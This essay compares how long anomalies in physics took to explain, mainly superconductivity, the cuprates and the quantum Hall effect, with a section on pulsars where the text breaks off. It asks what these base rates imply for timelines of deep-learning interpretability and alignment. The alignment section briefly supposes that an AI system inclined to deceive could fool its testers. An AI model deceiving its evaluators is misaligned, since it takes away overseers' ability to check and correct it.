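# How Long Anomalies in Physics and Biology Took to Explain, and What That Implies for the Science of Deep Learning

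## Anomalies, explanations and base rates

Scientists have explained some puzzling discoveries within months, but others have taken decades. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory in Leiden found that mercury loses its electrical resistance a few degrees above absolute zero. Physicists call this superconductivity, and they took 46 years to derive it from the behaviour of electrons and atoms, according to *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010). In the fractional quantum Hall effect, electrons move in a thin layer at very low temperature and in a very strong magnetic field, and the resistance across the current changes in steps that correspond to fractions such as one third. Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui discovered the effect in 1982, and Robert Laughlin explained it within a year, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1998) for their Nobel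 Prize.

Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, has produced puzzles of its own. People who worry about the safety of those systems would like to know how long these puzzles will take to explain. They could guess from how long earlier puzzles in physics and biology took, but that history may not support such a guess.

### Where a lag starts and ends

An *anomaly* is an observed regularity or fact that the accepted theory of its time does not predict or explain. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, the physicist Alan Lightman and the astronomer Owen Gingerich define it almost the same way, as an observed fact that is hard to explain within the existing conceptual framework. The *explanation lag* is the time from the first clear report of an anomaly to the first explanation that the field came to accept.

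Both dates can be hard to determine. According to *Remarks on the first hundred years of superconductivity* (2011), Kamerlingh Onnes at first thought the vanishing resistance of mercury was natural and expected, and he realised he had found something new only after further work, some of it on mercury doped with gold. The start date is much harder to determine when nobody found the fact odd before it was explained. Lightman and Gingerich argue that scientists recognise certain anomalies only after a new theory has explained them, a pattern they call *retrorecognition*.

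The end date is also debatable. Laughlin's theory implied that the electrons in the layer form "quasiparticles" carrying a fraction of an electron's charge. Several groups observed these directly only shortly before 1998, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences treated those measurements as the conclusive verification. If an explanation counts only once it has been conclusively verified, the lag for the fractional quantum Hall effect would be about fifteen years.

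### Three rungs of explanation

The choice of what counts as an explanation can change a lag by decades. The least demanding standard is an *empirical rule*, a formula that fits the observations without explaining them. In 1885 Johann Balmer found one for the wavelengths of the four visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, λ = B·n²/(n² − 4), where B is a constant and n is 3, 4, 5 or 6. Niels Bohr explained the rule 28 years later, according to the Linda Hall Library. In his quantum theory of the atom, the electron can occupy only certain orbits, and each of these lines is produced when it drops from a higher orbit to the second. The theory's equation for the wavelengths has the same form as Balmer's.

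The next level up is a *phenomenological theory*, which describes and predicts a system's large-scale behavior without deriving it from the system's parts. The brothers Fritz and Heinz London published one for superconductors in 1935. Their equation relates the current in a superconductor to the magnetic field and implies that the field dies away within a short distance of the surface, as experimenters had seen. It does not explain why electrons behave this way. Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau went further in 1950, and Europhysics News (2004) calls it astonishing how much of superconductivity physicists could describe quantitatively without knowing the mechanism.

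A *microscopic theory* derives a system's behaviour from its parts and their interactions. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published one for superconductivity in 1957, which physicists call BCS theory.

The lag for superconductivity is 24 years if the Londons' theory counts as the explanation, 39 if Ginzburg and Landau's does, and 46 if only BCS does. Shomar (2008) argues in *Phenomenologism vs fundamentalism* that the Ginzburg–Landau model has proved more fruitful than BCS for understanding superconductors and predicting their features. *Experimental studies of superconducting gap structure and quantum fluctuations in novel superconductors* (2023) gives this some support, noting that Ginzburg–Landau theory also describes properties of unconventional superconductors for which BCS fails, although it cannot account for the microscopic origin of the effect. Which theory matters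 depends on what someone wants the explanation for, so a lag means little unless it is quoted with the theory that ends it.

### Counting past cases

A *base rate* is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. If seven of ten earlier anomalies took more than twenty years to explain, the base rate for taking that long is 70 percent.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases that the forecaster chooses as comparable. For example, a forecaster might choose quantum effects in solids discovered after 1926, when physicists had quantum mechanics. That class includes the fractional quantum Hall effect but excludes superconductivity, which was discovered in 1911 and took 46 years to explain.

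A *censored case* is an anomaly that is still unexplained at the time of counting, so its lag is known only to exceed its present age. High-temperature superconductivity is an example. Two researchers discovered it in 1986 in copper-oxide compounds called cuprates. Physicists agreed at once that the BCS mechanism in its classic form could not be responsible, but they disagreed about what was. *The battle of High Temperature Superconductivity* (2015) likens the dispute to a war still in progress. The anomaly is still unexplained today, so its lag is more than 40 years, with no known upper limit.

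Historians of science tend to write about solved problems, but counting only those underestimates how long anomalies take to explain, because slow cases are more likely to still be open at the time of the count. Suppose that physicists explained three anomalies after 1, 5 and 20 years, and that two more remain open after 40 and 50. The median for the three solved cases is 5 years. The median for all five is 20 years, regardless of whether or when the open ones are solved.

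Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. In *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) simulated 1,000 patients from a distribution with a true median time of 25, cutting off follow-up at random times so that, on average, about 31 percent of cases would be incomplete. Discarding the incomplete cases gave a median of 22.06. The error was larger among slow cases, with an estimated upper quartile of 30.42 when the true value was 35.37. The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gave a median of 25.09. At each time an event occurs, it takes the share of cases still under observation that got past that time without the event, and it multiplies these shares together. An incomplete case counts as under observation until its record stops, so the estimate takes into account that it lasted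 at least that long.

This remedy leaves two difficulties with anomalies unresolved. The first is that an apparent anomaly can turn out to be a faulty measurement, leaving nothing to explain. Statisticians call an event that prevents the one being studied a competing risk. Alligon and colleagues cite transplant data in which analysts who treated death as ordinary censoring put the five-year probability of relapse at 0.515, when the correct figure was 0.316. A historian who counted faulty measurements as open anomalies would likewise overestimate the chance of an explanation. The second difficulty is retrorecognition, in which scientists notice an anomaly only once they have explained it. If this happens with some anomalies, then others of the same kind are in the textbooks now, unnoticed, and no estimator can recover cases that nobody has listed.

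### Neural networks and what is puzzling about them

A *neural network* is a long calculation made of simple steps. It takes in numbers that encode, say, the words of a question or the pixels of a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums. A large model has billions of weights. "Deep" in deep learning means the network has many layers.

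*Training* is how the weights get their values. Engineers choose the layout of the network, a dataset, an objective that measures how bad the network's outputs are (the *loss*), and a rule for changing the weights, which usually start out random. The simplest rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. The computer works out which way is uphill, moves every weight a little way downhill, and repeats this a great many times. Nobody writes the resulting skills into the weights by hand. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah: such systems are "grown more than they are built". (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI developer that he and Olah helped to found.)

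A neural network can show anomalies even though its makers chose every rule it follows. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight and update. They attribute the difficulty to complexity: a huge number of weights influence one another through nonlinear steps, and nobody has found a simple description of the data's structure.

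Deep learning presents several fairly specific puzzles. The loss of a deep network is non-convex, and theory gives no general guarantee that gradient descent will find a good solution, yet it usually does. Networks with more weights than they seem to need also perform well on new data, better than classical learning theory can guarantee. Networks with different designs, and even some trained on images and others on text, develop similar internal representations, though how similar depends on the measure researchers use.

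*Scaling laws* describe how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size, data or computing power. The loss follows a power law, roughly L ∝ N^(−α) for a model of size N. Researchers find the exponent α by fitting a curve, and according to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict it in realistic settings. Balmer's formula was in a similar position when it fit hydrogen's spectral lines but no theory explained why.

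Some of these are anomalies only in a weak sense. Classical theory gives guarantees about the worst case, and better results in the typical case do not contradict them. The theory still fails to predict those results, which is enough to meet the definition above, but this is a milder failure than when an observation contradicts a law of physics.

Two research programmes are trying to climb the rungs. *Mechanistic interpretability* reverse-engineers the internal computations of trained networks, and its results so far are mostly qualitative. *Learning mechanics* is the name that Simon and colleagues gave in April 2026 to an emerging mathematical theory of how networks train. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics.

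### Why the lag matters for alignment

*Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A developer who cannot tell how a system arrives at its outputs has difficulty ruling out that it will cause unintended harm. Testing the system's behaviour is of limited help because, as Amodei argues, a system inclined to deceive could also deceive its testers. If safety depends on understanding networks, researchers need that understanding before developers build the systems that require it.

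In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it came that early, reliable diagnosis would arrive three to nine years after such AI. Anthropic had the more optimistic goal of detecting most model problems reliably by 2027. Meanwhile, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have kept training larger and more capable models. Several released models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

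Partial progress can still help, and Amodei expects each advance to make more problems visible. But the level of explanation also matters. A scaling law can forecast a model's loss without indicating whether the model will deceive its users, so the field could explain several of its puzzles and still lack the understanding that alignment needs.

### Four views of the lag

One view is that explanations in deep learning will take decades, since superconductivity took that long and, as Simon and colleagues observe, major sciences have usually needed at least several decades to develop. A more optimistic view is that they will take months, because physicists who already have the right basic laws can sometimes explain a surprise almost at once, as Laughlin did. Others expect deep learning to go faster than the natural sciences did because people build networks and have *full observability* of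 them, meaning that they can record every internal variable exactly and rerun the system at will. Sceptics make no forecast, because they think past anomalies are too dissimilar, and their dates too uncertain, to supply a base rate.

Much of the disagreement over whether explanations in deep learning will take decades or months is about whether the field already has its *framework*, the basic concepts and laws scientists use to build explanations. Schmalian judges that it was hopeless to explain superconductivity before quantum mechanics arrived in 1925–26. The argument that engineered systems can be explained sooner depends on whether it helps to know a system's equations and record its every state. Turbulent fluids are a hard test of that argument because physicists have long known the equations that govern them. People also disagree about whether accurate prediction counts as explanation,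 and whether having many more researchers helps a field explain its anomalies sooner. The sceptic's position is the most vulnerable to a simple count of cases, because it weakens if lags show a stable pattern across different reference classes when unsolved cases are included.

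## Superconductivity and the case for expecting decades

Some people expect the puzzles of deep learning to last for decades because a neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of interacting parts. Physicists have sometimes needed a working lifetime to explain such systems, even when the best theorists of the day worked on the problem. Superconductivity is the standard example.

Simon and colleagues give this view some support, though they don't hold it themselves. They remark that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop, and they offer this as a reason not to be too discouraged. They are answering the objection that competent researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for so long that they would have found one by now if it existed. But they also list ten open problems, including how to predict the exponents of scaling laws, and expect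 that a theory could solve them within the next decade.

They name no particular sciences and give no dates, so whether the several decades have already passed depends on when we start counting. Theorists have studied artificial neurons since the mid-twentieth century, which is already several decades. But large networks became successful much more recently, and some of the regularities that now puzzle researchers, such as the similar internal representations of different networks, showed up only in the last few years. If we count from these later developments, most of the several decades are still ahead.

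### Before quantum mechanics

In 1911 physicists pictured a metal as a gas of electrons moving among fixed ions. An electric field pushes the electrons along, and collisions with the ions hold them back. This picture, which Paul Drude had developed, gives the conductivity as

σ = ne²τ/m

where n is the number of electrons per unit volume, e and m are the charge and mass of an electron, and τ is the average time between collisions. The theory had a good record. It accounted for the Wiedemann–Franz law, which relates how well a metal conducts heat to how well it conducts electricity. But it gave no definite expectation for the lowest temperatures, according to Sauer, in *Einstein and the Early Theory of Superconductivity, 1919–1922*. Lord Kelvin had argued that the resistance of every substance would grow without limit there, which was part of Kamerlingh Onnes's reason for measuring it. He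 found the opposite. In Drude's formula, zero resistance requires an infinite τ, and nothing in the theory explained why electrons should all stop colliding at one particular temperature.

Albert Einstein tried to explain superconductivity in 1922. Leiden had made him a special professor two years earlier, partly in the hope that he would help direct the experiments in Kamerlingh Onnes's laboratory. He suggested that electrons pass continuously from molecule to molecule along closed chains. Such chains would depend on the material's chemistry, so neither they nor the current could cross from one superconductor into a different one. Kamerlingh Onnes put lead in contact with tin and found that the current did cross. A postscript to Einstein's paper reports the result.

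Others had similar ideas. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, proposed chains of fluctuating electric dipoles in 1915, and Kamerlingh Onnes proposed filaments along which electrons slide without hitting any atoms. Einstein admitted that physicists knew far too little about the quantum mechanics of composite systems to turn such vague ideas into a theory. Sauer agrees that anything like the modern explanation was out of reach, since nobody yet had the concept of a quantum-mechanical wave function. More talent would not have shortened this part of the delay.

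### Theories that Bloch's theorem ruled out

Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger formulated quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926, and physicists quickly applied it to solids. By 1928 Heisenberg had used it to explain magnetism and Felix Bloch had worked out how electrons move through a crystal. An account of ordinary conductors soon followed. Schmalian judges that the main tools for a theory of superconductivity were by then available or soon would be, but physicists did not produce the theory until 1957.

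Bloch and Lev Landau independently took magnets as their model. A magnet is magnetised in its state of lowest energy, without anything outside to magnetise it, so perhaps a superconductor in its lowest state carries a current. In a paper of 1933, Landau wrote the free energy, the quantity that a system at a fixed temperature settles into minimising, as

F(j) = F(0) + (a/2)j² + (b/4)j⁴

where j is the current, b is positive, and a changes from positive to negative as the metal cools through its transition temperature. Above the transition the minimum lies at j = 0. Below it the minimum lies at j² = −a/b, so a current flows by itself.

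Bloch did not publish his version, because he proved that it was wrong. Suppose that N electrons in their lowest state have a total momentum P, and so carry a current. Now give every electron the same small extra momentum δp. The electrons are as likely as before to be in any given set of positions, so the energy of their repulsion and of their attraction to the ions stays the same. Their kinetic energy changes by

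ΔE = δp·P/m + N(δp)²/2m

If δp points against P, the first term is negative, and for a small enough δp it outweighs the second. The new state then has less energy than the lowest-energy state, which is a contradiction, so P must be zero. Bloch's theorem ruled out both Landau's proposal and Bloch's own. Theorists of the time also liked to cite Bloch's joking second theorem, that every theory of superconductivity can be disproved.

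In 1932 Niels Bohr and Ralph Kronig pursued a different idea, in which the electrons freeze into a rigid lattice that slides through the metal. Bohr withdrew his article at the proof stage because of Bloch's criticism. Kronig published his, but it was wrong too, because he had overestimated the quantum fluctuations that were supposed to stop the lattice from getting stuck.

### The Meissner effect and the London equation

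Kronig's sliding lattice was a sophisticated version of the common assumption that a superconductor is simply a perfect conductor, a metal in which τ is infinite. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld ruled this out by finding that a superconductor expels magnetic fields from its interior.

In a perfect conductor, an electric field accelerates the electrons with nothing to slow them:

∂j/∂t = (ne²/m)E

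In a perfect conductor, any change in the magnetic field creates an electric field, which drives currents that cancel the change, so the magnetic field deep inside never changes. If an experimenter cools a metal until it conducts perfectly and then switches on a magnet, the field stays out. If the experimenter switches on the magnet first, the field is already inside when the metal cools, and it stays there. Meissner and Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor pushes the field out in the second case too, so its state depends on its present temperature and surroundings, not on its history.

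Fritz and Heinz London turned this into an equation by a surprisingly simple step. For a perfect conductor, the equation above and Faraday's law of induction together give

∇×(∂j/∂t) = −(ne²/mc) ∂B/∂t

where B is the magnetic field, c is the speed of light and ∇× measures how strongly a quantity circulates around a point. Because both sides are rates of change, the equation restricts only changes in the field and permits an old field to persist. The Londons dropped the time derivatives:

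∇×j = −(ne²/mc) B

(Schmalian prints both equations without the minus sign, but the field would not decay without it.) Together with Ampère's law, the new equation implies that any magnetic field decays exponentially below the superconductor's surface, over a distance λ = √(mc²/4πne²). The Londons chose this equation because it reproduced what Meissner and Ochsenfeld had observed.

The experiment did not convince everyone. When Heisenberg took up superconductivity after the Second World War, he still treated perfect conductivity as the primary fact and the expulsion of the field as secondary. He claimed to have derived the London equation, but Schmalian points out that his calculation assumed there was no field in the metal from the start, which is the one case in which a perfect conductor and a superconductor behave alike. In 1948 Fritz London showed that Heisenberg's theory could not produce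 superconductivity. The same year Max Born and Kai Chia Cheng proposed another spontaneous current, apparently unaware that Bloch's theorem applied to their case.

### What physicists knew by 1956

The Ginzburg–Landau theory of 1950 reused the form of Landau's failed theory. It expands the free energy in powers of a wave function ψ that extends through the whole superconductor, rather than in powers of the current. The leading terms are a|ψ|² + (b/2)|ψ|⁴, where the coefficient a again changes sign at the transition. |ψ|² gives the density of superconducting electrons. Further terms describe how ψ varies from place to place and how it responds to a magnetic field.

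The best clue to the mechanism came the same year. Emanuel Maxwell at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington and Bernard Serin's group at Rutgers University each compared samples of mercury made from different isotopes, and found that lighter mercury becomes superconducting at a higher temperature. Isotopes of an element have the same electrons, but their nuclei differ in mass, which changes how fast the ions vibrate, so the vibrations had to be involved. Herbert Fröhlich had predicted this *isotope effect*. He and John Bardeen independently concluded in 1950 that vibrations produce a net attraction between electrons. A passing electron draws nearby ions towards it. The ions are heavy and move back slowly, so a patch of positive charge remains after the electron has passed and attracts a second electron. Physicists call the quanta of these vibrations *phonons*.

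Knowing the cause did not immediately give physicists a theory. Robert Schrieffer recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Macroscopic Quantum Phenomena from Pairing in Superconductors*, that Fröhlich's theory reproduced the isotope effect but failed to predict other properties of superconductors, and that Bardeen's similar attempt also ran into difficulties. Bardeen's account, reprinted in *BCS: 50 Years* (2010), describes the main remaining problem as how phonons could produce an *energy gap*, the minimum energy needed to disturb the superconducting state.

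Physicists had other hints. In 1953 Brian Pippard concluded from a range of experiments that a disturbance at one point in a pure superconductor affects the superconducting electrons up to about a ten-thousandth of a centimetre away, a distance spanning thousands of atoms. According to Europhysics News, Max Robert Schafroth had pointed out in 1951 that no one could obtain the Meissner effect by starting from independent electrons and adding small corrections. In 1954 he, Stuart Butler and John Blatt formulated a theory based on pairs of electrons. In the autumn of 1956 Richard Feynman said he thought Fröhlich and Bardeen had the right model and that it only needed solving. He had calculated the corrections very accurately and still found no superconductivity.

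### How BCS theory works

Two electrons cannot occupy the same quantum state, so in a cold metal they fill the available states from the lowest energy up to a sharp edge called the *Fermi level*. In 1956 Leon Cooper considered two extra electrons just above this edge, with opposite momenta and opposite spins, and supposed that they attract each other slightly. He found that above the filled states the two electrons bind however weak the attraction is, whereas in empty space a very weak attraction would not hold them together. The bound electrons are now called a *Cooper pair*.

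If one pair can lower its energy in this way, so can all the electrons near the Fermi level, so the filled states Cooper started from are no longer the metal's lowest-energy state. It was hard to describe an enormous number of overlapping pairs. In January 1957 Schrieffer guessed a wave function for all of them at once, and he, Bardeen and Cooper developed it into BCS theory within the year. Breaking a pair takes a minimum amount of energy, which is the energy gap. Near absolute zero the gap is about 3.5 kTc, where Tc is the transition temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The gap shrinks to zero as the metal warms to Tc. In a cold enough metal there is too little thermal energy to break the pairs, so they keep moving and the current meets no resistance.

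In its simplest form the theory gives the transition temperature as

Tc = 1.13 θ exp(−1/N(0)V)

Here θ is the Debye temperature, which expresses the highest frequency of the crystal's vibrations as a temperature. N(0) is the number of electron states per unit of energy at the Fermi level, and V is the strength of the attraction. The product N(0)V is a pure number. With θ = 300 K, a value of 0.3 for this product gives

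Tc = 1.13 × 300 × exp(−3.33) ≈ 12 K

A value of 0.2 gives 2.3 K, and 0.1 gives only 0.015 K. The formula also accounts for the isotope effect, because lighter ions vibrate faster and so have a higher θ.

The exponential explains why Feynman found nothing. The usual way to treat a weak force in quantum mechanics is *perturbation theory*: the physicist solves the problem without the force and then adds corrections proportional to its strength, to the square of its strength, and so on. Writing x for N(0)V, this amounts to looking for

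Tc = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³ + …

Each coefficient depends on a derivative of Tc at x = 0. Every derivative of exp(−1/x) is the same exponential multiplied by powers of 1/x, and as x shrinks, the exponential falls faster than any such power grows. At x = 0.01, for example, 1/x¹⁰ is 10²⁰, while exp(−1/x) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. All the derivatives therefore go to zero at x = 0, which makes every coefficient zero. Even a hundred correctly calculated corrections would still give a transition temperature of zero.

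This does not result from the simplifications in BCS theory. In *Critical Temperature and Energy Gap for the BCS Equation*, Hainzl and Seiringer (2008) proved that, for a broad class of weak attractions, the transition temperature has the form A exp(−B/λ), where λ is the strength of the attraction. De Llano (1991) found the same behaviour in Cooper's problem in one and three dimensions, and noted that it severely limits the transition temperatures that BCS theory allows.

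In *Electron‐phonon interactions and superconductivity* (1973), Bardeen wrote that the theory would have been very difficult to deduce from the equations of quantum mechanics alone, and that nobody would have believed the result. It helped that experimenters had already established so much about how superconductors behave.

### Where the 46 years went

With hindsight the lag divides into periods according to what physicists were missing.

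| Period | Years | What physicists lacked | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911–1926 | 15 | Quantum mechanics | Heisenberg's and Schrödinger's papers |
| 1926–1933 | 7 | The fact that superconductors expel magnetic fields | Meissner and Ochsenfeld's experiment |
| 1933–1950 | 17 | Evidence of what makes the electrons cooperate | The isotope effect |
| 1950–1957 | 7 | The concept of a state made of overlapping pairs | Cooper's calculation and BCS theory |

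The boundaries between periods are less clear than the table suggests. The longest period includes the Second World War, and Schmalian notes that the Nazis' rise to power in 1933 abruptly moved research out of Germany and changed many physicists' priorities, so some of those 17 years reflect politics more than the difficulty of the problem. The isotope effect also may not have been strictly necessary. Cooper's calculation uses only the quantum mechanics of the 1920s and some attraction between electrons, whatever its source. In principle someone could have done it around 1930, although Bardeen's remark is a reason to doubt that anyone would have thought to.

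How much of this history applies to deep learning depends on what the field is missing. If it already has its basic concepts and laws, the first 15 years don't apply and 31 remain. Simon and colleagues also think that experiments on networks are unusually easy to design and repeat. If that means the decisive experiments will come quickly, another 24 years don't apply. That leaves the last seven, when physicists knew the right force and had two good phenomenological theories but still lacked the concept they needed. Even under these favorable assumptions, the history suggests that an explanation would take years, not months. Whether more researchers would have shortened those seven years is a separate question.

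However, once physicists had the concept of pairing, they could reuse it. By 1960 Lev Pitaevskii had applied it to liquid helium-3, whose atoms repel each other at short range. He argued that the atoms could still pair if they stayed far enough apart for the weak attraction between them to take effect. A slow first explanation can speed up later ones, and the cuprates show to what extent.

### What BCS theory leaves unexplained in the cuprates

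Georg Bednorz and Karl Alexander Müller reported in September 1986 that a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen superconducts at 35 K, 12 degrees above the previous record. Within months another group reached 93 K with a related compound. According to Science (2006), the record for such materials was 138 K.

These temperatures are hard to explain with phonons. In the formula above, with θ still at 300 K, a transition at 93 K requires N(0)V to be about 0.77. The formula assumes a weak attraction, so it doesn't apply at that value. Versions of the theory for stronger attraction have a practical limit on the transition temperature, and the cuprates exceed it.

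Electrons in an ordinary metal hardly affect one another, but in a cuprate they repel each other so strongly that, before its composition is altered, one electron is stuck on each copper ion and the compound is an insulator. It becomes a superconductor only when chemists change its composition to remove some of the electrons, a process called *doping*. In 1994 John Kirtley and Chang Tsuei of IBM showed that the wave function of a pair is shaped like a four-leaf clover, known as *d-wave*, whereas in a conventional superconductor it is a sphere. The two electrons in a d-wave pair sit on neighbouring copper ions and never on the same one. Phonons would not easily produce this shape, but Philip Anderson and other theorists who favoured purely electronic explanations had predicted it.

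BCS theory also assumes that a superconductor is an ordinary metal above its transition temperature, but the cuprates are not. Over part of the doping range, their resistance rises in direct proportion to temperature, which physicists do not expect of an ordinary metal at low temperatures. At lower doping, a gap opens in the electrons' energy levels at temperatures well above the transition. Physicists disagree about whether this *pseudogap* comes from electron pairs that have already formed or from something that competes with superconductivity.

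So the central idea of BCS theory has survived, since the electrons in cuprates do pair. The dispute is over what pairs them.

### Three proposals and their difficulties

*40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors* (Bathinda, 2026) sorts the leading proposals into three schools. The first keeps the structure of BCS theory but replaces phonons with waves of magnetism. In an undoped cuprate, the spins of neighbouring electrons point in opposite directions, and fluctuations of this pattern could bind electrons as vibrations of the crystal do in mercury. Anthony Leggett argued that the magnetic waves belong to the same electrons that are pairing, so the attraction should weaken as more of them pair. Phonons avoid this problem because they belong to the ions, which hardly change when the electrons pair. Anderson objected that the magnetic interactions are also too fast to act like the slow vibrations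 in BCS theory. Bathinda thinks a more realistic model that includes the oxygen atoms may answer Anderson's objection, but he calls the point debatable.

The second school holds that repulsion alone is enough. This sounds impossible, but the BCS equation for the gap allows it:

Δ(k) = −Σ Γ(k,k′) Δ(k′) / 2√(ε(k′)² + Δ(k′)²)

Here Δ(k) is the gap for electrons with momentum k, ε is their energy measured from the Fermi level, Γ is the strength of the interaction and the sum runs over all k′. For a repulsion, Γ is positive. If Δ had the same sign everywhere, the two sides of the equation would have opposite signs and there would be no solution. A solution exists if the repulsion is strongest between electrons whose momenta differ by a particular amount Q and Δ changes sign between k and k + Q, because the two minus signs then cancel. A d-wave gap changes sign this way. But physicists can follow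 the argument clearly only when the repulsion is weak, and in the cuprates it is not.

The third proposal is Anderson's own. Electrons on neighbouring copper ions have lower energy when their spins are opposite, an effect called *superexchange*. Anderson argued that this effect draws them into pairs directly, without any waves passing between them. His proposal has had the most striking recent test. In 2022 Shane O'Mahony and colleagues studied a cuprate of bismuth, strontium and calcium in which the height of certain oxygen atoms above the copper varies across the crystal, in a pattern that repeats every 26 ångströms (2.6 billionths of a metre). The height changes the energy needed to move charge between copper and oxygen, and superexchange should be weaker where that energy is larger. They scanned the surface with a superconducting tip to measure how the density of electron pairs varied.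 The density fell steadily as the energy rose, with a slope of −0.81 ± 0.17 per electronvolt, in reasonable agreement with a prior calculation. Bathinda regards the result as an important step, though he describes the connection between that calculation and superexchange as very subtle.

None of the three explains a pattern that Louis Taillefer and collaborators found in heavily doped cuprates. After suppressing superconductivity with a strong magnetic field, they write the metal's resistance as AT + BT², where T is temperature. A is zero in samples that never superconduct, and where it is not zero, the transition temperature rises in proportion to it. The same holds for several other families of superconductor. This suggests that what scatters the electrons is linked to what pairs them. Bathinda, for one, would consider the cuprates solved once a theory derived this proportionality and explained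 why superconductivity is most robust near a doping of 0.19. But in 2006 Steven Kivelson of Stanford told Science that the problem was so hard that "there isn't an obvious criterion for right". Without an agreed criterion, physicists could disagree about whether the lag had ended.

Phenomenological models, a less demanding kind of explanation, have done better. A 2006 formula by Lev Gor'kov and Gregory Teitel'baum treats the number of charge carriers in one family of cuprates as a fixed part plus a part freed by heat, and it reproduces measurements across a wide range of temperatures and dopings. A model by Victor Barzykin and David Pines does the same for the magnetic behaviour. Both describe the metal from which superconductivity emerges but don't explain the pairing of charge carriers.

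### Papers without agreement

The cuprates are better evidence for expecting decades than mercury is. Physicists had quantum mechanics and the concept of pairing from the start, and far better instruments than Kamerlingh Onnes had. They also worked hard, publishing more than 100,000 papers on high-temperature superconductors by 2006, according to estimates that *Science* cited without naming their source. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) searched by keyword for publications on all kinds of superconductivity and found 179,538 from 1950 to 2025. The two counts cover different things, but the comparison suggests that the earlier one may be too high.

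To find out what these papers had concluded, Cheng and colleagues took the most cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers, and had a language model score each one from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine possible mechanisms. Only 5,446 papers supported any mechanism, and these supported 1.79 on average. Until the late 1980s most support went to phonons. After the discovery of the cuprates, it split among several rival mechanisms, many of which physicists still contest. The scores are rough, since the model worked mainly from abstracts and the team tested the stability of its scores on only 50 papers. The sample also mixes the cuprates with other superconductors, including ones that phonons do explain. Still, the result fits the team's report that complete agreement is extremely hard to reach even among themselves.

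Other assessments from 2026 are similar. Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, calls the understanding of cuprates "still fragmented", though he believes the final explanation will be about as simple as BCS theory. Bathinda writes that the idea that repulsion causes pairing has gained support since 2015, but he doesn't claim that it is settled.

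These two cases cannot show that systems of many interacting parts are always slow to explain. Both come from one area of physics, and they are famous partly because they took so long. Electrons also interact strongly in the fractional quantum Hall effect, yet Laughlin explained it in only a year. Anyone who expects deep learning to take decades to explain therefore has to argue that neural networks are more like cuprates than like the electrons in that effect.

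Physicists had to make the same kind of judgment about the cuprates, and some of their forecasts are on record. At a meeting in New York in March 1987, prominent physicists said that the new superconductors would soon be explained. Neil Ashcroft, a Cornell theorist who had organised the session, told his students a few months later that the problem would remain the outstanding one in his field for 25 years. He pointed out that the materials contained four or five elements in elaborate layers and broke the known rules for what makes a good superconductor. In 2006 Kivelson predicted a solution within ten years. The problem was still open when these two periods ended, in 2012 and 2016.

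## Pulsars, fission and the quantum Hall effect: the case for expecting months

The physicists who promised an early explanation of the new superconductors in March 1987 had precedents. Laughlin had quickly explained the fractional quantum Hall effect only four years earlier. In 1968 astronomers had a good idea of what pulsars were three months after hearing of them, and two physicists worked out nuclear fission over Christmas 1938. People who expect explanations in deep learning to take months regard cases like these as normal. They think an explanation comes quickly once scientists have the basic laws and a clean measurement, and that superconductivity is a misleading example because physicists lacked those laws when it was discovered in 1911.

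### A star that keeps time

In 1965 Antony Hewish of Cambridge designed a radio telescope to study distant galaxies, which twinkle at radio wavelengths as their signals pass through the gas streaming out from the Sun. It started surveying the sky in July 1967, and Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student, went through the paper charts. Hewish (1974), in *Pulsars and High Density Physics*, recalls that around the middle of August she showed him a fluctuating signal from a direction in which sources rarely twinkle strongly. (Astronomy's *Feb. 24, 1968* (2026) puts her discovery in July.) They first suspected electrical interference. On 28 November they found that the source was emitting regular pulses just over a second apart, and in December they established that the interval between pulses was constant to better than one part in a million.

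Each pulse lasted about 16 milliseconds at any one radio frequency. Light travels about 4,800 kilometres in that time, so the source could not be much larger than a small planet. Signals from the far side of a larger source would have arrived late enough to lengthen the pulse. Hewish seriously considered that the signals might be artificial. He kept the discovery quiet for some weeks while he checked whether the source was orbiting a star, as an inhabited planet would, and found that it was not. The discovery paper, published on 24 February 1968, tentatively attributed the pulses to the vibrations of a white dwarf or a neutron star.

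A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of an ordinary star, about the size of the Earth. A neutron star is far denser, with a radius of about 10 kilometres. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had proposed in 1934 that neutron stars might exist, but nobody had knowingly observed one.

In May 1968 Thomas Gold of Cornell University argued that the source was a neutron star that rotates and emits a beam of radio waves. A telescope registers a pulse each time the beam sweeps past, as a sailor sees a lighthouse flash. The main argument for this needs only Newton's law of gravity. A star that rotates once in a time P holds together only if gravity at its equator is strong enough to keep the surface moving in a circle:

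GM/R² ≥ 4π²R/P²

where M is the star's mass, R is its radius and G is the gravitational constant. For a star of average density ρ, the mass is (4/3)πR³ρ. The radius then cancels, which leaves

ρ ≥ 3π/GP²

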